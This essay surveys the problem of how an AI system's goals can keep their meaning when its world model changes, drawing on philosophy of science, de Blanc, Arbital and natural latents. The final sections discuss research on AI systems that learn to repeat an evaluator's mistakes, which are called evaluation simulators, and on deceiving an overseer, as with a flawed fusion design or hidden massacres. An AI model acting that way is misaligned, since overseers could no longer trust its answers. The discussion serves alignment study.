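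Two models can also divide up the same facts differently. One psychologist might treat depression as a hidden condition that causes insomnia, fatigue and low mood. Another might think these symptoms cause one another, with no underlying condition. Both models could predict patients' answers to a questionnaire equally well. In the goal "reduce this patient's depression", the word "depression" refers to a variable in the first model, but in the second someone has to decide which combination of symptoms it refers to.

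### Whatever bangs the shutters

Philosophers of science faced a version of this problem when they asked what words like "atom" refer to. In a 1929 essay, Frank Ramsey suggested treating such words as placeholders. The villager's theory is that the ghost is a dead relative who listens to the family and bangs the shutters when he is angry. Ramsey would restate this as "there is something that is a dead relative, listens to the family, and bangs the shutters when angry". The restated theory makes the same predictions about shutters, and we can understand it without already knowing what "ghost" means.

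David Lewis turned this into an account of reference in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970). A theoretical term names whatever uniquely fills the role that the theory describes. If nothing fills it perfectly, the term names the thing that comes near enough, and if nothing comes near, it names nothing. The account works well for "molecule", which names something even though Perrin's hard elastic spheres don't exist, because something comes near enough to filling their role. It gives no clear answer for the ghost. Wind does the banging, but it isn't a dead relative and doesn't listen to anyone, and those parts of the role matter most to the villager. A role can also have too many candidates, as happens with mass and stiffness if our only evidence is the film of the block.

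The mathematician Max Newman found a deeper difficulty in 1928, in a response to Bertrand Russell. Russell had argued that from perception we can learn only the structure of the unseen world, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. We might claim, for example, that three unseen things stand in some relation that runs from the first to the second, from the second to the third, and from the first to the third. We could pair a teapot with a sock, the sock with the Moon, and the teapot with the Moon, and that list of pairs would be a relation with the required structure. Any three objects would do, so we learn from the claim only that at least three things exist. Russell admitted that Newman was right.

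A goal that specifies only structure would be just as empty, because any world with enough objects would satisfy it. The natural reply is that the relation must be real, such as causing or being heavier than, and not an arbitrary list. Lewis later argued that some properties are more natural than others and that words tend to refer to the more natural ones. But the structure doesn't show which relations are natural. A simplicity prior could rank them, but only relative to a description language, as with the invisible spectator.

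### A corridor with one place too many

An agent can run into the same problem on its own by improving its model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and whose model defines temperature by the motion of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic and may not appear at all. De Blanc calls this predicament an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things a model contains.

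His solution is to translate each state of the new model into states of the old one. If the translation φ gives old state o a probability φ(o | s) when the new state is s, the agent can value the new state at

Σ φ(o | s) × U(o),

where U is the old utility function and the sum runs over the old states.

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a translation in the other direction and tests the two together. We translate a new state into the old model, use the old model to predict the result of an action, and translate that prediction back. It should match the new model's prediction. The same should hold when we start with a state in the old model, and the two models should also predict the same sensor readings. An algorithm searches for the pair of translations with the smallest total mismatch.

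He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four places in a row, and it wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that there are five places. In the best of ten runs, the algorithm matched the ends with the ends, the second place with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the new middle place almost evenly between the old second and third. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as common sense suggests it should. If it had wanted to stand in the old third place, it would now value the fourth place at 1 and the middle at about 0.5, and common sense is a much weaker guide to whether that is right.

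This method partly avoids Newman's objection because both models have the same sensors and actions, which tie their structures to something fixed. The objection still applies where the sensors show nothing. De Blanc requires that the names of the states make no difference, and that two models with identical structure translate into each other perfectly. In Anna's simplest model of the spacecraft, command A leads to a state called "watered", command B leads to one called "dry", and no signal ever comes back. Suppose she wants the plant watered, then finds the wiring diagram and learns that A leaves it dry. Her new model has the same structure as her old one, with the names swapped. The perfect translation therefore matches the old "watered" with the new "dry", so her goal becomes to keep the plant dry and she continues to send A.

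Anna wouldn't make this mistake in practice, because she knows what water does to plants on Earth. A larger model that included those plants would break the symmetry. But the example shows how much the method relies on the rest of the model to give a state its meaning. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, and says he wants to raise the question, not settle it.

### The wrong kind of carbon

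On the Arbital page *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it had vast computing power. He chose diamond because the goal seems easy to define. A companion page, *Ontology identification problem*, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

An ideal Bayesian whose hypotheses are computer programs still wouldn't know where in a program to find those atoms. It can check a program's output against its webcam, because both are streams of bits in the same format. But no general rule picks out the part of the program's working memory that stands for carbon. Even the watcher in Schmidhuber's world, who has found the short program behind the oak, would need such a rule to read off the atoms' positions. Arbital gives an extreme case, a program that predicts the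 webcam well by simulating a universe where an advanced civilisation evolves and works out the predictions. To count the diamonds outside the simulation, we would have to look for the concept of diamond in its inhabitants' thoughts.

We could avoid this by allowing only hypotheses written in a fixed format. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Every hypothesis then describes a universe of indivisible atoms, with carbon as type 6, and the utility function counts the type-6 atoms bound to four others. When the agent experiments, it sees the effects of nuclei and quantum mechanics, which none of its hypotheses contains directly. Its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer, built of indivisible atoms, simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent will then try to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer, and it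 is hard to predict what it would do in our universe.

Arbital points out that this agent behaves exactly like one that believes in quarks but doesn't care about anything made of them. Universes with quarks don't affect either agent's choices. If they have zero probability, they add nothing to expected utility. If they have positive probability but the same utility whatever happens in them, they add the same amount to the expected utility of every action. So in effect the first agent wants diamonds made of indivisible carbon, which don't exist.

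A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would keep making diamonds. Lewis's account supports the same choice, since such atoms come closest to filling the old role. But Arbital offered no formula that would produce this behaviour, and there is sometimes more than one sensible answer. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* counts any nucleus with six protons as carbon, however many neutrons it has. That definition includes carbon-14, but only someone who had heard of neutrons could have written it, so programmers in 1900 would have had no view about carbon-14 for the agent to follow.

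People face harder cases of the same kind. *Ontology identification problem* compares carbon-14 to chimpanzees, which have many of the traits that make us value people, including empathy and the ability to plan, but smaller frontal cortexes and no recursive language. We can know this and still disagree about how much chimpanzees matter. Anyone translating "person" into facts about brains would have to take a side in that disagreement.

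### Whose prior?

These examples assume the agent has one model at a time. In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, Kosoy objects that a learning agent has a prior over many models, so its utility function needs a meaning in all of them from the start. She proposes a single coarse model that never changes. Every detailed hypothesis includes a map from its states to those of the coarse model, and the reward depends only on the coarse state.

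For the oak, the coarse model might have three states, "sound", "rotten" and "fallen", and a rule that a rotten tree falls in any year with a probability between 0.05 and 0.5. One hypothesis could describe the spread of a fungus and another the motion of every molecule. Both are acceptable if their states can be mapped onto those three and a rotten tree's yearly chance of falling stays within that range. "Rotten" will therefore always have a meaning, even as the agent learns new physics.

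This works only if the coarse model is vague enough. A coarse model with indivisible carbon atoms would fail just as the diamond agent did. If the villager's coarse model has a ghost in every state, she can't entertain any hypothesis without one. Two hypotheses could also match on every molecule and every observation but put the boundary between "sound" and "rotten" at different stages of decay. No data would favour either, so the prior would permanently determine what the agent's goal referred to. Kosoy leaves open how much an agent can be sure of learning when its hypotheses are indistinguishable.

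Abram Demski, whose posts are the source of Wentworth's term "pointers problem", doubts that we should look for a general rule for matching one model to another. He thinks the person's own preferences should decide how to handle a mismatch. He argues that a helper should adopt the person's prior along with their utility function.

Suppose the villager gives the ghost a probability of 0.9, and thinks that burning incense raises her utility by 10 if he exists and lowers it by 1 whether or not he does. For her, burning it has an expected utility of 8. A helper that substituted its own disbelief would never burn any, and she would have no reason to want its help. Now suppose the helper has evidence that is a thousand times more likely if there is no ghost. If it starts from her prior, the odds that the ghost exists fall from 9:1 to 9:1,000, and the expected utility of burning incense falls to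 about −0.9. The helper then stops burning it, for reasons she would accept if she saw the evidence. So if she is open to the evidence, the helper loses nothing by starting from her prior.

Kosoy agrees with Demski about this and notes a puzzle. If the helper has the same prior and goal as the villager, and she already acts well according to them, it's hard to see how the helper could do better. Kosoy answers that the helper can observe and do different things, including using a powerful computer.

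Real people's beliefs are full of mistakes, so Demski wants a helper to use the prior they would endorse on reflection, not whatever prior their behaviour suggests. The difference matters most when a discovery removes something central to their beliefs. If the villager justifies honesty, hard work and family loyalty by what her ancestors would think, she could learn that there are no ancestral spirits and still not know what to value next, and she may distrust her own first reaction. It seems right for a helper to respect how she would want to work this out. But "endorse on reflection" still needs a definition, and two reasonable ways of reflecting might lead her to different conclusions.

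### Variables that every good model determines

Anyone who explains the data well enough can calculate certain latent variables in another agent's model. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when this is possible. Alice and Bob have models that give the same probabilities to data in two parts, X₁ and X₂, but may have quite different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable must satisfy local independence, which means that it explains everything the two parts have in common. Alice's variable is a natural latent if an observer can also work out its value from X₁ alone, and from X₂ alone.

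If it is, then Alice's variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob has chosen. To see why, suppose that X₁ is a leaf, X₂ is a piece of bark from the same tree, and Alice's variable is whether the tree is an oak or a pine, which either part reveals. Suppose also that, given the value of Bob's variable, the tree could still be an oak with probability 0.7 or a pine with probability 0.3. The leaf and the bark are independent given Bob's variable, so one would indicate an oak and the other a pine with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. But they never disagree, and Bob's model gives the data the same probabilities as Alice's. The chance of disagreement is zero only if one of the two probabilities is 1, so Bob's variable must determine what kind of tree it is.

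Nothing weaker would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use the leaf itself as his latent variable, since the leaf and the bark are trivially independent once we know the leaf. Alice's variable then has to be a function of the leaf. Bob could instead use the bark, so her variable has to be a function of the bark too.

Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example. In a closed container of gas that has settled down, widely separated samples have the same temperature. Someone who knew the speed of every molecule in one cubic millimetre of air from either side could calculate it to within a few millionths of a degree. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing more about the molecules' motions in one place from those in the other, because collisions scramble them. Even if Bob has never heard of temperature, he has enough information to calculate it if he has a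 variable that accounts for what the two samples share.

The agreement between parts is rarely perfect, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. In their example, Carol considers every value of a coin's bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always have the same majority unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. The batches are independent given the bias, so by the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

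The oak's species comes close to being a natural latent. A botanist can identify it from either a leaf or an acorn. It doesn't explain everything the leaf and the acorn have in common, because they also share a genome, a summer's weather and the tree's state of health. But the argument about Bob required only that Alice's variable be identifiable from either part. So anyone who can explain everything the leaf and the acorn share can also work out the species, even if their model has no word for it.

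The position of one carbon atom in a twig is different, because the rest of the tree doesn't reveal it. Bob's model can explain everything the twig and the trunk have in common without including a variable for that position. If his model includes individual atoms, he may still understand a goal about that one, but Alice can't count on it. The same distinction applies to the film of the block on its spring. Either half of the film reveals the ratio of stiffness to mass, so a goal about the ratio carries over to any model that explains what the halves share. A goal about the mass itself may not carry over, because neither half reveals it.

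The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions about the two parts and agree on how to separate them, and that Bob's variables explain the whole connection between the parts. Many sets of data have no natural latent. An exact one exists only when the parts are independent apart from some strict constraint that links them. Wentworth and Lorell hope that scientists could use their conditions to choose concepts that will carry over to the next theory, but they acknowledge that two agents who want to communicate would still have to find out which words refer to which variables.

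Even a perfect translation may not preserve what someone cares about. Suppose the shutters at both ends of the village bang on the same nights, and the villager can tell from either end that her great-grandfather's ghost is angry. The wind explains everything the two ends have in common, so by the theorem the ghost's anger is a function of the wind, which is the visitor's variable. The ghost is angry whenever the wind is above a certain strength. The visitor can predict exactly what the villager will say about the ghost and, under this translation, could keep him permanently calm by planting trees as a windbreak. But that would only quiet the shutters, when the villager wanted her dead great-grandfather to be at peace.

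### Questions the questioner can't check

One commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that an advanced AI system will understand English, so we can find the variable in its model that matches ours by describing it in a sentence. This is more plausible now than it was in 2020, since current language models usually interpret words like "tree" or "happy" as people intend, without a definition. Another commenter was less sure, because physicists kept words like "gravity" through several changes of theory and meant something different by them each time.

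Wentworth replied that it isn't enough for the right variable to exist somewhere in the system. Suppose developers have trained a system to get someone to press a button, and that person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion generator. The system may represent exactly what that person wants and still provide a design whose flaws the person will notice only after pressing the button.

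Friedl and colleagues prove a result that supports Wentworth's reply even if the first commenter is right about language. They assume that the developers and the system model the world with the same variables, and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. An honest system answers with the value it considers most probable, which can still be wrong because its evidence is imperfect. But the developers can't directly reward true answers about something they don't observe, only answers that match their own best guess.

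Suppose a system learns to classify pieces of computer code as correct or faulty, and an engineer marks its answers. This example is from Friedl and colleagues, with invented numbers added here. The training set has 10,000 pieces of code, and the engineer judges every one correctly. A system that outputs its own best guess can get full marks, but so can one that predicts what the engineer would think, so the training set can't distinguish between them. But if both are then given 100 pieces of code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to spot, the first system labels them faulty and the second labels them correct.

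*The Pointers Problem* gives a grimmer example. An AI system shows a person pictures of possible worlds and learns the person's values from how they rank those worlds. The person ranks a world low when its news broadcasts show mass graves, but doesn't notice killings that never made the news. The system may conclude that people prefer massacres to go unreported.

Friedl and colleagues define an evaluation simulator as a system that gives the evaluator's answers, and they prove two theorems about when training produces one. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, the system earns the most reward by repeating them. Every system good enough to find the best policy in all circumstances will then be an evaluation simulator. This holds for almost all environments in which the system makes a single decision, the best decision depends on the circumstances,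 and the decision affects nothing else that the reward depends on.

The other theorem is about evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the reward follows the evaluator's best guess, and the training method doesn't favor one system over another when both are equally capable in the training situations, training may produce a simulator instead of an honest system, even with perfect feedback.

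Friedl and colleagues summarise this as an impossibility for all feedback-based training that depends only on a system's behaviour. That goes slightly beyond the theorem, which assumes that the method is indifferent. A method can judge systems purely by their behaviour and still tend to produce some kinds more than others, such as simpler ones. This tendency works like a prior and could favour either honest systems or simulators. The theorem doesn't establish how likely either is. But anyone who claimed a guarantee of honesty would have to show that the tendency favours honest systems. Good training results wouldn't show this, because simulators get them too. The theorem doesn't cover methods that also examine a system's internal workings, and Friedl and colleagues encourage researchers to develop them.

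Friedl and colleagues set aside the case where the two sides have different variables, and ask what an honest answer would be when the question concerns something missing from the answerer's model. If the villager asks whether her great-grandfather's ghost is angry tonight, the visitor could say yes, because the wind is strong, or say that there is no ghost. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the most probable value of the variable in question. The visitor has no such variable, so the definition doesn't determine which answer is honest.
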